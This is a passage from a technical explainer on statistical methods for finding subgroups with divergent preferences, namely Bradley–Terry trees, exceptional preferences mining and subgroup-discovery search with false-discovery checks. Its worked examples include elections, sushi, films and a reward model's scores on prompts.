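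where $T_g$ is the total contribution of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of rows and $v$ is the average squared contribution, here 0.2275. This gives 89.0 + 9.9 = 98.9, when chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. With more than two items, each row has several contributions, and a matrix of their variances and covariances replaces $v$.

For a numerical descriptor such as age, the analyst sorts the rows by age and keeps a running total of the contributions. If preferences do not depend on age, the total fluctuates around zero. If younger people choose an item more often than predicted and older people less often, the total rises to a peak near the age at which preferences change, then falls back. The test statistic is the largest squared total over all possible cuts, scaled for the position of the cut, and its p-value is adjusted for the search over cuts. The analyst fits the model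 only once per node, because testing another descriptor only changes the order in which the contributions are added.

With two items and a yes-or-no descriptor, the statistic has an exact link to the impurity tree:

$$S = n \times \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{impurity}}.$$

Splitting off the hurried prompts has a gain of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.0225, and 1,000 × 0.0225 / 0.2275 is again 98.9. So both trees would choose the same split among such descriptors, and both put a rare subgroup at the same disadvantage. The difference is that a given gain counts as stronger evidence in a larger dataset.

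A result can be significant even when both groups prefer the detailed answer, because the parameters also differ if one group prefers it more strongly. The analyst therefore still has to compare each leaf's ranking with the aggregate to find reversals.

### Photographs and universities

In the paper's main application, 192 people aged 15 to 77 looked at photographs of the six finalists in the 2007 season of *Germany's Next Topmodel*, a television contest. Each person chose the more attractive woman in all 15 pairs. There were five descriptors, and the first round of tests gave these corrected p-values:

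| Descriptor | p-value |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.0008 |
| Watched the season regularly | 0.0067 |
| Gender | 0.022 |
| Knew the women or the show | 0.13 |
| Saw the final or knew who won | 0.75 |

The tree first split on age, with the best cut at 52. Among people up to 52, it split on regular viewing (p = 0.017), and among those who had not watched regularly, on gender (p = 0.007). No further test was significant. The next table gives each finalist's worth in the four leaves. Worths are positive numbers that sum to 1, and the chance that one finalist beats another is the first's worth divided by the sum of their worths.

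| Leaf | People | Barbara | Anni | Hana | Fiona | Mandy | Anja | Chance that Hana beats Barbara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 52, regular viewers | 35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Up to 52, other men | 71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 60% |
| Up to 52, other women | 56 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Over 52 | 30 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 37% |

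The last column averages 51% when weighted by leaf size. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that people had no preference between Hana and Barbara, although every leaf had a clear one. Anja came second among people over 52 and fifth or sixth in every other leaf. The order of Hana, Fiona and Mandy in the oldest group means little because their worths are almost equal. Strobl and colleagues suggest that regular viewers may have responded to the finalists' personalities, which the photographs do not show.

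The second application used a survey of 303 business students in Vienna, who compared six foreign universities as places to study and could answer "undecided". The tree first split the students by whether they spoke good Italian (p < 0.001). It then split the Italian speakers by Spanish (p = 0.018) and the others by French (p < 0.001), and finally split the French speakers by field of study (p = 0.007). London was the first choice in three of the five leaves. Paris led among the French speakers who specialised in commerce, and Barcelona among students who spoke both Italian and Spanish.

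The Barcelona leaf contained only eight students, which the researchers' minimum of five allowed. Its worth of 0.43 for Barcelona, against 0.21 for London, is therefore a rough estimate, even though the test that separated the group was significant. The model also had a parameter for how often students were undecided. The stability test covers both this parameter and the worths, so the tree could split merely because one group says "undecided" more often.

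### Rankings of algorithms across datasets

The rows can also be datasets instead of people. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets of purchases, ratings and similar records. Each dataset was a row, and in each pair of algorithms, the one that recommended more accurately on that dataset won. The descriptors included the number of users, the number of interactions and whether the dataset was sequential, meaning that the order of a user's actions helps to predict the next one. An analyst could arrange a reward model's scores in the same way, with prompts in place of datasets and response types in place of algorithms.

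The researchers grew one tree with a forced first split on sequentiality and another without constraints. Rankings were mostly stable across sequential datasets, but on the others they depended on the numbers of users and interactions. Because the split was forced, it is not evidence that sequentiality matters. However, in a separate comparison of the 20 most and 20 least sequential datasets, two algorithms designed for sequences, SASRec and GASATF, fell from first and second place on the most sequential datasets to tenth and eleventh on the least sequential, while an older method, ALS, rose from eleventh to second.

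The trees did not predict rankings on new datasets much better than a single ranking for all of them. The comparison also included a covariate model, in which each algorithm's strength changes linearly with the descriptors. With 14 algorithms there are 91 pairs, so the published Kendall correlations translate into these approximate distances:

| Model | Kendall correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
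|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry ranking for all datasets | 0.489 | 23.3 |
| Bradley–Terry tree | 0.501 | 22.7 |
| Covariate model | 0.572 | 19.5 |

When Grishina and colleagues trained on only 59 datasets, the tree picked the best algorithm for a new dataset 13% of the time, compared with 15% for the single ranking and 24% for the covariate model. The tree probably did poorly because each leaf has 13 free worths to estimate from only some of the 59 datasets. A tree is easier to read than a table of coefficients, but an analyst with few rows should check whether its leaves predict anything that the aggregate ranking does not.

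### The regression trunk

The Bradley–Terry regression trunk combines a covariate model with a small tree. Baldassarre, Dusseldorp and colleagues (2022), in *The Bradley–Terry Regression Trunk approach for Modeling Preference Data with Small Trees*, write the strength of item $i$ for person $h$ as

$$\lambda_{ih} = \lambda_i + \sum_p \beta_{ip}\,x_{ph} + \sum_t \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[h \in t].$$

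The first term is the item's general strength, and the second adds the separate effect of each descriptor $x_p$. The last term adds an adjustment for the leaf $t$ that contains the person, with one leaf as the baseline. The tree therefore only has to capture combinations of descriptors whose effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. At each step, the algorithm makes the split that most improves the fit of the whole model. It then prunes the tree by cross-validation.

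The pruning rule picks the smallest tree whose cross-validated error is within $c$ standard errors of the lowest. In simulations with no real combined effects, $c = 0$ produced at least one false split in 75% to 100% of datasets, depending on the setting, while $c = 0.7$ did so in at most 4%. In simulations with one real combined effect, $c = 0.9$ recovered exactly the right pair of descriptors in at least 90% of datasets. The paper recommends values of $c$ between about 0.5 and 1.

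In the paper's example, 100 students at the University of Cagliari ranked five qualities of an ideal professor. The pruned trunk had five leaves, defined by grades, age and course credits. Clear explanation ranked first in three of the leaves.

The trunk has few leaves but many parameters. With seven descriptors, five items and five leaves, it has 48, whereas a Bradley–Terry tree with five leaves would have 20. Its leaves also mean something different from those of a Bradley–Terry tree. If being in a hurry only raises the strength of concise answers, the second term captures this, and the trunk needs no leaf for hurried users even though their ranking reverses. An analyst looking for divergences therefore has to calculate the full ranking for each kind of person. The current version does not accept ties, incomplete rankings or descriptors with more than two unordered categories, which rules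 out most preference data for language models.

### How Bradley–Terry trees compare with impurity trees

A Bradley–Terry tree needs only comparisons between items that recur across rows, as in Chatbot Arena's votes, whereas an impurity tree such as CRIT needs a complete ranking in every row. A missing comparison adds nothing to its row's contribution. In the Vienna survey, 91 students never compared Paris with Milan because of an oversight, but the tree still used all 303 students.

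Missing comparisons can create a false split. The fitted scores can depend on how often each pair occurs, so two groups with identical preferences could get different scores just because they saw different pairs. Before interpreting a split, the analyst should check that both groups compared roughly the same mix of items.

For datasets without recurring items, one solution is to replace the worths with weights $w_k$ on measured features $f_k$ of the responses, such as length, so that

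$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,(f_{k,A} - f_{k,B})\Big).$$

A row's contribution for feature $k$ becomes $(y - p)(f_{k,A} - f_{k,B})$, and the stability test works as before. The tree would then separate prompts where people value length from prompts where they do not. Strobl and colleagues listed models with item features as future work.

Bradley–Terry trees are also less biased towards descriptors with many possible cuts. They choose the descriptor before looking for the cut, and Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Random Forests* that separating these steps reduces the bias. With two response types and ten unordered topics, the test compares all the topics at once and requires a statistic of 16.9 for significance at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 for a yes-or-no descriptor.

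The test also provides a stopping rule, so the tree needs no separate pruning. In a large dataset, though, the rule is too permissive. Suppose annotators make 100,000 comparisons and choose the detailed answer 65% of the time in one half of the data and 66% in the other. The statistic is about 11, which is significant even after correction for 20 descriptors, but a difference of one percentage point rarely matters. Strobl and colleagues advise a stricter significance level for very large samples. A minimum difference in preference would address the problem more directly.

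In other cases the rule stops the tree's growth too early. If preferences depend only on the combination of length and topic, as in the earlier example, neither descriptor shows instability alone, so the tree stops at the root. An impurity tree that grows to full size before pruning may make an arbitrary first split and then find the pattern.

The Bradley–Terry tree cannot detect differences between groups that consist only of cycles. Suppose one group of annotators has the cycle described earlier, in which detailed beats concise, concise beats refusal and refusal beats detailed, each by two to one, and a second group of equal size has the reverse preferences, also by two to one. Every response type wins half of its comparisons in both groups, so the fitted worths are equal, the contributions sum to zero in each group and the test detects nothing. The impurity tree would split the groups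 with a gain of 0.083. Such perfect symmetry is unlikely in practice, but the test also misses the cyclic part of any other difference.

### Using a reward model's scores

An analyst can fit a Bradley–Terry tree to a reward model's scores by counting the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, but this ignores the size of the score gap. The analyst can instead replace the win with $\sigma(d)$, the probability that the reward model assigns to a score gap of $d$, so that a tiny lead counts as about half a win.

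The third option is to analyse the gaps themselves, which are comparable across prompts. The general algorithm behind Bradley–Terry trees, model-based recursive partitioning (MOB), accepts many kinds of model. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe its simplest version, which fits only an average in each node. Each row then contributes its gap minus the average gap, and the test checks whether these deviations vary systematically with any descriptor. However, the average can favour one answer even when the other wins most comparisons. If the detailed answer leads by 0.2 on eight prompts and trails by 3 on two, it wins 80% of the comparisons but has an average gap of −0.44.

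Whichever input the analyst chooses, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that repeating a comparison can give a different result, but a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. If refusals lose every comparison, their estimated worth has no finite value, because lowering it always improves the fit slightly. *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* adds a penalty on large parameters to keep its estimates finite, because near-perfect records caused the same problem when raters compared outlines of brain tumours. For a subgroup search, it is simpler to drop a response type that always loses, and this hides no differences between a subgroup and the aggregate.

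Noiseless scores also weaken the stopping rule. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) used MOB to imitate other models' predictions, with 1,000 training cases and at least 50 cases per leaf. When the target was a linear model with a smooth interaction between two variables, the trees averaged 15.78 leaves whether the significance level was 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001. Because the predictions had no noise, every remaining difference was significant, and only the limits on depth and leaf size stopped the trees. A different algorithm, which required each split to reduce the error by at least 15%, produced about two leaves and still explained 96% of the variation in new data, compared with 99.9% for the larger trees.

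Growth should be less extreme with a real reward model, because variation the descriptors do not explain acts like noise in the test. Even so, with thousands of generated prompts, the analyst should set a minimum leaf size and a minimum difference between leaves in advance rather than rely on the p-value to limit the tree.

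## Searching directly for the subgroups that differ most

A tree puts every prompt in exactly one leaf, so its first split limits the conditions it can find later. *Discovering a taste for the unusual* (de Sá, Duivesteijn and colleagues, 2018) describes a search without this restriction, called exceptional preferences mining. A subgroup is any set of rows that meets a conjunction of conditions, such as "under 20 words and not about code", and subgroups may overlap. The method scores each candidate by how far its rankings deviate from those of the whole dataset, adjusts the score for subgroup size, and lists the highest-scoring candidates. It uses the same table of rankings and descriptors as an impurity tree.

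### Preference matrices and quality measures

The method first turns each ranking into a preference matrix. The entry for items $i$ and $j$ is 1 if the ranking puts $i$ above $j$, −1 if it puts $j$ above $i$, and 0 if they tie. The average of these matrices over the whole dataset is $M_D$, and the average over a subgroup $S$ is $M_S$. If a row does not compare two items, the average for that pair leaves the row out. The difference matrix is

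$$L_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_D - M_S).$$

Without ties, $L_S(i,j)$ is the share of all rankings that put $i$ above $j$ minus the share of the subgroup's rankings that do. An entry of 0.3 means support for $i$ over $j$ is 30 percentage points lower in the subgroup than overall.

Very small subgroups often have extreme entries by chance, so each measure multiplies the deviation by $\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the subgroup's share of the data. This factor is 1 for the whole dataset, 0.5 for a quarter of it and 0.1 for 1% of it. De Sá and colleagues use four main measures:

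| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rankingwise norm | $\sqrt{w}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_S(i,j)^2}$ | Does the ranking as a whole differ? |
| Rankingwise covariance | $-\sqrt{w}\;\mathrm{cov}(M_D, M_S)$ | Do the preferences run against the aggregate ones? |
| Labelwise norm | $\sqrt{w}\,\max_i \sqrt{\sum_j L_S(i,j)^2}$ | Does any one item do unusually well or badly? |
| Pairwise maximum | $\sqrt{w}\,\max_{i,j} \lvert L_S(i,j)\rvert$ | Does any one pair of items compare differently? |

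The covariance treats the entries of each matrix as a list of numbers. The labelwise norm would suit a search for prompts on which refusals score unusually well, regardless of how other response types score. The original version of the method, in *Exceptional Preferences Mining* (de Sá, Duivesteijn and colleagues), used the plain average of a row instead of its norm, so an item that gained against one rival and lost equally against another scored zero.

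### Two subgroups with the same score

In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the reward model prefers the detailed answer to the concise one on 60 prompts and always ranks refusal last. With the items in the order detailed, concise, refusal, the preference matrix for the whole dataset and the difference matrix for the short prompts are

$$M_D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & 1 \\ -0.2 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{short}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 & 0 \\ -0.3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

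The 0.3 is the fall in support for the detailed answer, from 60% overall to 30% on short prompts. On longer prompts, support rises to 90%, so the difference matrix is the same with the signs switched. Each group contains half the data, so the size factor is 0.71 for both. The table also includes a version of the rankingwise norm in which each entry is the most common value (the mode) instead of the average.

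| Measure | Longer prompts (same order as aggregate) | Short prompts (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rankingwise norm | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Labelwise norm | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pairwise maximum | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Rankingwise covariance | −0.34 | −0.30 |
| Rankingwise norm, using modes | 0 | 1.00 |

The two norms and the pairwise maximum do not depend on the sign of the deviation, so they cannot distinguish a group that strengthens the aggregate preference from one that reverses it. To find reversals, an analyst has to check whether the largest entries of $M_S$ and $M_D$ have opposite signs.

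The covariance measure does rank the short prompts higher, but both scores are negative because both groups agree with the aggregate about refusals. When scores are negative, the size factor penalizes larger subgroups instead of favoring them. A subgroup of 1% with exactly the aggregate preferences would score −0.05, ahead of both groups in the table. If the analyst drops refusal, which never wins, the short prompts score +0.03 and the longer ones −0.06, as they should.

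The version with modes responds only when the most common preference changes, so it detects reversals well but crudely. As de Sá and colleagues point out, if 51% of the whole dataset prefers one item and 51% of a subgroup prefers the other, the score is high even though the two groups differ by only two percentage points. They recommend using both versions.

The rankingwise norm is closely related to the gain that an impurity tree uses to choose splits. For a subgroup and its complement, without ties,

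$$(\text{rankingwise norm})^2 = 2\,(1-w) \times \text{gain}.$$

A tree gives one gain to the whole split, but the norm scores each side separately and gives the smaller side a higher score. The 30 prompts about code score 0.31, slightly above either group based on length, although the tree splits on length first. The difference matters more for rare subgroups. In the earlier example, the tree split the prompts evenly instead of isolating the 2% on which concise always wins. The pairwise maximum is 0.11 for that 2% and 0.08 for each half, so a direct search would list the rare subgroup first.

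### Elections, sushi and films

De Sá and colleagues tried the measures on several datasets of rankings. In the German federal election data, each row is a district that ranks five parties by votes. For 2005, the pairwise maximum ranked East Germany first. The liberal FDP beat the Left party in 75% of all districts, but the Left party beat the FDP in all 87 eastern ones. The next subgroup was districts with an average income of at most 16,979. The Left party beat the Greens in 88% of these districts, although the Greens beat the Left party in 72% of all districts.

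In the sushi data, 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi, and over 98% of the rankings were unique. A subgroup was therefore unlikely to share one ranking, but the labelwise norm still found groups with unusual opinions about a single kind. The highest-scoring subgroup was men over 30, most of whom put sea urchin in their top four. In the whole sample, more than half ranked it fifth or lower, and one in five ranked it last.

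The film data covered 602 people who had rated all seven of the most-rated films on the website MovieLens. One of the two subgroups found using the labelwise norm was people over 34 living in the southern United States, below latitude 32.9 degrees. *American Beauty* ranked third overall but sixth in this group. The group's average ranking disagrees with the overall average ranking on 4 of the 21 pairs of films, and three of those pairs include *American Beauty*.

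The number of subgroups found varied greatly by measure. The next table shows how many single-condition subgroups had significant scores when compared with shuffled data.

| Dataset | Rankingwise norm | Norm, using modes | Covariance | Labelwise norm | Pairwise maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German election, 2005 | 59 | 19 | 0 | 59 | 62 |
| German election, 2009 | 55 | 18 | 1 | 53 | 59 |
| Films | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
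| Sushi | 25 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 20 |

The covariance measure found almost nothing because it requires most of a group's preferences to oppose the aggregate. Few real groups meet that requirement, and few groups of prompts are likely to meet it for a reward model, since most kinds of prompt will share preferences such as correct answers over incorrect ones. The pairwise maximum with a check on signs is more useful for such data.

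De Sá and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They replaced each ranking with a single number, its Kendall correlation with the average ranking, and used an existing tool, CAREN, to look for subgroups in which these numbers had an unusual distribution. On the 2009 election data, CAREN and the rankingwise norm returned the same top five subgroups in a slightly different order, with East Germany first in both. The approach works with tools designed for ordinary numerical data, and low correlations directly indicate disagreement with the aggregate. However, a correlation does not show which items changed places, so the analyst still has to examine the preference matrix.

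### Consistency within a subgroup

Averaging can hide opposite preferences within a subgroup. If a reward model ranks response types "detailed, concise, refusal" on half of the prompts in a subgroup and in reverse order on the other half, every entry of $M_S$ is zero, just as it would be if all three types tied on every prompt. De Sá and colleagues ignore subgroups whose entries are all zero, but this rule doesn't exclude a subgroup with a 55/45 split, which has small but nonzero entries. The rule can also discard a useful result, because a topic that combines two opposite rankings may contain two subgroups worth separating.

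Verhaegh, Kiezebrink and colleagues (2022), in *A Clustering-Inspired Quality Measure for Exceptional Preferences Mining*, propose a measure that rewards consistency:

$$\varphi = \frac{\alpha}{\beta + 1}\;\xi.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average distance from the subgroup's rankings to a reference, $\beta$ is the average distance between rankings inside the subgroup, and $\xi$ is a correction for size. Any distance between rankings can be used, including the Kendall distance. A subgroup split into two opposed camps has a large $\beta$, which lowers its score. If all the rankings in a subgroup are identical, $\beta$ is 0.

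The measure leaves two decisions open, and Verhaegh and colleagues found that both changed the results considerably. One is whether to use the complement (all rows outside the subgroup) or the average ranking of the whole dataset as the reference. The table uses the 100 prompts to show why this matters. It gives the Kendall distance without the size correction, which is the same for both halves.

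| Subgroup | Distance to complement | Distance to aggregate ranking | Distance inside, $\beta$ | Score against complement | Score against aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompts | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Short prompts | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Comparing each half with its complement gives both halves the same distance, so only their consistency determines which scores higher. The longer prompts score higher because they are more consistent, even though their ranking matches the aggregate ranking. Comparing each half with the aggregate ranking instead puts the short prompts far ahead.

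The other decision is how to correct for size. Verhaegh and colleagues tried no correction, the square root that de Sá and colleagues use, and entropy, which is highest when a subgroup contains half the data:

| Subgroup's share of the data | No correction | Square root | Entropy (in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

They tested every combination on data from the 2021 Dutch general election. The rows were 351 municipalities, the items were 37 parties, and the 83 descriptors included age distribution and migration background. Each subgroup had to contain at least 10% of the municipalities, and each search returned 20 subgroups.

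With the complement as the reference and no size correction, the search found subgroups that nearly all had unusual rankings but were barely larger than the minimum size. With the square-root correction, the 20 subgroups were large and had consistent rankings, but none deviated from the national ranking. The unusual rankings were in their complements, which the search did not report. For example, one subgroup contained municipalities where at most 92% of people had a Dutch background. In the remaining municipalities, a Christian party, the CU, placed lower than it did nationally.

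With the square root, consistency still dominated the score even when the national ranking was the reference. Switching to entropy let the search find unusual subgroups of a reasonable size. Entropy with the average ranking as reference is the best-supported choice for this measure, though the evidence comes from one election. The square root may still suit de Sá and colleagues' measures, which do not give higher scores for consistency and did find unusual groups with it. Entropy favours subgroups close to half the data, so it is less suitable for finding rare prompts.

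In simulations, Verhaegh and colleagues planted a subgroup covering a quarter of the rows. The new measure and the older ones always ranked this subgroup first if it reversed the whole ranking or moved the last item to the top. If it only swapped neighbouring items, and there were 32 items and 32 descriptors, the new measure missed it with either size correction, but the rankingwise norm still found it.

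### Searching without testing every condition

Ten yes-or-no descriptors give only 1,160 conjunctions of up to three conditions, so a computer can score them all, but 100 descriptors give over 1.3 million. Numerical descriptors add even more, because a search usually splits each one at several values.

Most studies therefore use a heuristic search. De Sá and colleagues use best-first search, which starts with no conditions, scores every subgroup with one condition, and then adds conditions to the highest-scoring candidates first. Verhaegh and colleagues use beam search, which extends only a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. Both methods can miss the best subgroup, because they may drop a condition that is weak alone but strong in combination with others, or run out of time before reaching that combination.

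Branch and bound can guarantee finding the best subgroup without scoring every candidate. *Efficiently Discovering Locally Exceptional yet Globally Representative Subgroups* (2017) describes the standard version. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates an optimistic estimate, an upper limit on the score that any subset of the candidate could reach. If this limit is below the best score so far, the algorithm can skip every refinement of that candidate.

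For the pairwise maximum, such a limit follows from the formula. Suppose that a share $\bar p$ of all rankings puts $i$ above $j$. Let $a$ be the share of the whole dataset that is in the subgroup and puts $i$ above $j$, and $b$ the share that is in the subgroup and puts $j$ above $i$. The best conceivable refinement would keep only rows with the same preference, so for this pair no refinement can score more than

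$$\max\big(\sqrt{a}\,(1-\bar p),\; \sqrt{b}\;\bar p\big).$$

Among the 100 prompts, the 20 in Spanish are evenly divided, so $a = b = 0.1$ and the limit is 0.19. The prompts about code already score 0.22, so the search can skip every combination that includes "in Spanish". The limit for short prompts is 0.35, so the search has to check combinations that include "short", and it finds that "short and not about code" scores 0.32.

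How much time this saves depends on the measure and the data. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) used optimistic estimates in exhaustive searches for subgroups on which a classifier performs badly. With one performance measure, they cut a search of credit data from about 1.25 hours to under 10 seconds, a 539-fold speedup. The gains were much smaller in other settings, and on the smallest dataset the extra calculations often made the search slower. Predicting which of two responses someone chose is also a classification task, so an analyst could use the same tool to look for prompts on which a reward model's score gaps predict people's choices poorly.

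If the exact search is still too slow, the analyst can accept an approximate answer. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) notes that branch and bound can stop early and still guarantee a result with at least a chosen fraction of the best possible score.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) gives another exact method, which searches for the conjunction whose share differs most between two sets of data. It writes the search as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the conditions and a minimum subgroup size, which standard solvers can handle. The software package *humancompatible.detect* (2025) implements the method. It was designed to detect bias, but the two sets could be prompts on which the reward model prefers the concise answer and prompts on which it prefers the detailed one. "Short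 and not about code" covers 35 of the 40 prompts in the first set and 3 of the 60 in the second, a difference of 82.5 percentage points. This score is proportional to the deviation times $w$, whereas the pairwise maximum uses $\sqrt{w}$, so it favours larger subgroups more strongly. The method handles only one pair of response types at a time.

### The best subgroup at each size

A guarantee of the highest score is only as useful as the score. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, object that any formula combining deviation with size fixes one trade-off between them, which may not be the one the analyst wants. They propose asking for the most deviating subgroup that contains at least a given number of rows, and repeating this for several minimum sizes. Using only conditions on length and topic, and looking only for reversals, the 100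 prompts give these answers:

| Minimum size | Best single conjunction | Prompts | Concise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | short and not about code | 38 | 92% |
| 50 | short | 50 | 70% |
| 70 | not about code | 70 | 57% |

The list shows the trade-off, and the analyst can choose a row depending on whether a narrow or a broad subgroup is more useful.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a single conjunction is often not the best subgroup. Their proof assumes that the data divides into regions, which they call atoms, and that the distribution of outcomes is the same throughout each atom. For any minimum subgroup size, an optimal subgroup can then be made from whole atoms plus part of at most one other. Describing such a subgroup may require an "or". For example, if a reward model prefers concise answers on short prompts about code and on long prompts about anything else, no single conjunction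 describes exactly those prompts.

Their method, AtomSD, uses the leaves of a tree as atoms and then builds a subgroup by adding or removing them one at a time. This second step is greedy because choosing the best combination of atoms is NP-hard. On 19 datasets with five minimum subgroup sizes each, AtomSD found the most deviating subgroup in 78 of 95 cases, measured on held-out data. The competing methods optimised their own scores and often returned no subgroup large enough, which counted as zero deviation. These experiments had one numerical outcome per row, so how well AtomSD works for rankings is unknown. A union of leaves may also combine kinds of prompt that differ from the aggregate for unrelated reasons, and the analyst would have to explain each kind separately.

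### Long lists and interactive search

A direct search tends to return the same finding many times. On the 2009 German election data, a search using the labelwise norm found 2,965 significant subgroups with up to two conditions, from only 412 districts. De Sá and colleagues observed that many of these were narrower versions of simpler subgroups and had almost the same average ranking.

Siegl and colleagues reduce this repetition by taking each subgroup's score and subtracting the best score among its more general versions. Among the 100 prompts, "short and not about code" scores 0.32 and the best of its more general versions, "short", scores 0.21, which leaves 0.11. "About code and at least 20 words" scores 0.17, less than the 0.22 for "about code" alone, so it drops out. But subtraction only removes subgroups that add conditions to a higher-scoring one, so two differently worded conditions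 that pick out nearly the same prompts can both remain.

*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) leaves more of the selection to the analyst. It maps how subgroups overlap and lets the analyst reweight criteria such as size and simplicity, or remove a condition to see what difference it makes. To respond quickly, it samples some rows and considers only conditions that at least one of them meets. A sample of 100 rows has a 63% chance of including a member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

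Sivaraman and colleagues tried the tool on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts with two responses each and labels for whether each response is safe. They described the prompts by 5,000 groups of related words, and a search of 75,000 rows took about six seconds. Exactly one response was safe for 15.9% of prompts overall, but for 29% of those asking for someone's address. The share rose above 38% when the prompt also contained "try" or "trying", a combination they noticed through the overlap map. These results measure the safety of the responses rather than which one people preferred, but a search for preference reversals could use the same descriptors.

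When several annotators judge the same items, a search can also combine conditions on the annotators with conditions on the items. *Identifying exceptional (dis)agreement between groups* looks for groups that agree or disagree with each other unusually in a particular context, such as members of parliament voting on one kind of proposal. In *DEvIANT*, Belfodil and colleagues search for contexts in which the members of one group agree or disagree among themselves more than usual. Both use branch and bound. In preference data, a search might find that older and younger annotators usually choose the same responses but differ on medical questions.

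### When to search and when to grow a tree

A direct search works better when the aim is to list exceptions, especially rare ones. It can report all Spanish prompts as one subgroup, while a tree may split them into several. It can also find a preference that depends only on a combination of two descriptors, if it scores all pairs of conditions or keeps enough weak candidates to reach the right pair.

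A tree is better for describing the whole dataset. An analyst can use it to report what share of prompts has each ranking, or to assign a new prompt to a leaf. A list of subgroups may describe the same 5% of prompts twenty times and leave out most of the others. A tree also produces far fewer findings to check. With only a few hundred prompts and many descriptors, a search over thousands of conjunctions will almost certainly find subgroups that appear to differ greatly just by chance, so a shallow tree is a safer place to start.

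## Checking that a subgroup is real

A subgroup that a search finds by chance is a false discovery. *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2018) defines a false discovery as a pattern that appears in a sample but does not hold in the population sampled. For a reward model's rankings, the sample is the set of prompts and responses, and the population is all the prompts and responses the analyst could have drawn.

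If an analyst tests 200 conditions that have nothing to do with the ranking, about 10 will pass at the usual 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance alone, must then be below 0.00025. To meet that threshold, the observed share must be about 3.66 standard errors or more from the expected share (a z of 3.66).

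In the earlier example, the reward model scores the detailed answer above the concise one on 60 of 100 prompts, but on only 15 of the 50 short prompts. Whether the short prompts differ from the aggregate is one question, and whether they reverse it is another:

| Question | Comparison | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do short prompts differ from the aggregate? | 30% with 60% | √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069 | 4.3 |
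| Do they have the opposite majority? | 30% with 50% | √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071 | 2.8 |

Only the first z exceeds 3.66, so the short prompts differ from the aggregate, but the data do not establish a reversal. With the same 70% majority for the concise answer, 84 short prompts would have been enough to establish one. The 50 prompts would also have been enough if the analyst had named "short prompts" as the only hypothesis before looking at the data, because the threshold would then have been 1.96.

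The first calculation treats the aggregate of 60% as a known constant, but it is an estimate from 100 prompts, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 69%. It is therefore barely clear that the detailed answer wins overall, and a reversal requires clear, opposite majorities in the aggregate and the subgroup. The calculation also partly compares the short prompts with themselves, because they are half of the 100. Comparing them with the other 50 prompts, where the detailed answer wins 45 times, gives a z of 6.1. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the first calculation's z of 4.3, but the evidence for a reversal is no stronger than before.

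The smaller leaf from the same tree does better. On short prompts that are not about code, the concise answer wins 35 times out of 38, which is 5.2 standard errors from an even split. The tree found this leaf in a second round of splitting, so the correction has to cover pairs of conditions. The 200 splits form 19,900 pairs, each with four combinations of yes and no, which gives about 80,000 candidates. This raises the threshold to about 5.0 standard errors, and the leaf still passes.

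The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when candidate subgroups overlap, as "under 20 words" and "under 21 words" do. If a few errors in a long list are acceptable, the analyst can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Siegl and colleagues do this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid however the tests depend on each other.

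### Separate data for finding and estimating

When a subgroup is chosen because it deviates most among many candidates, part of its deviation is usually due to chance, so an estimate from the same data will be too large. In *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) grow trees to find groups of people for whom a predictive model works unusually well or badly. They warn that the estimates in the leaves are likely to be biased if they come from the data used to grow the tree. Growing the tree on one part of the data and estimating on another removes this bias.

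Siegl and colleagues, who search for subgroups on which a classifier performs badly, also hold out a validation set. For each subgroup they find, they draw 1,000 random subsets of the validation set with the same size and class balance as the subgroup, and check how often a random subset's score is at least as extreme as the subgroup's.

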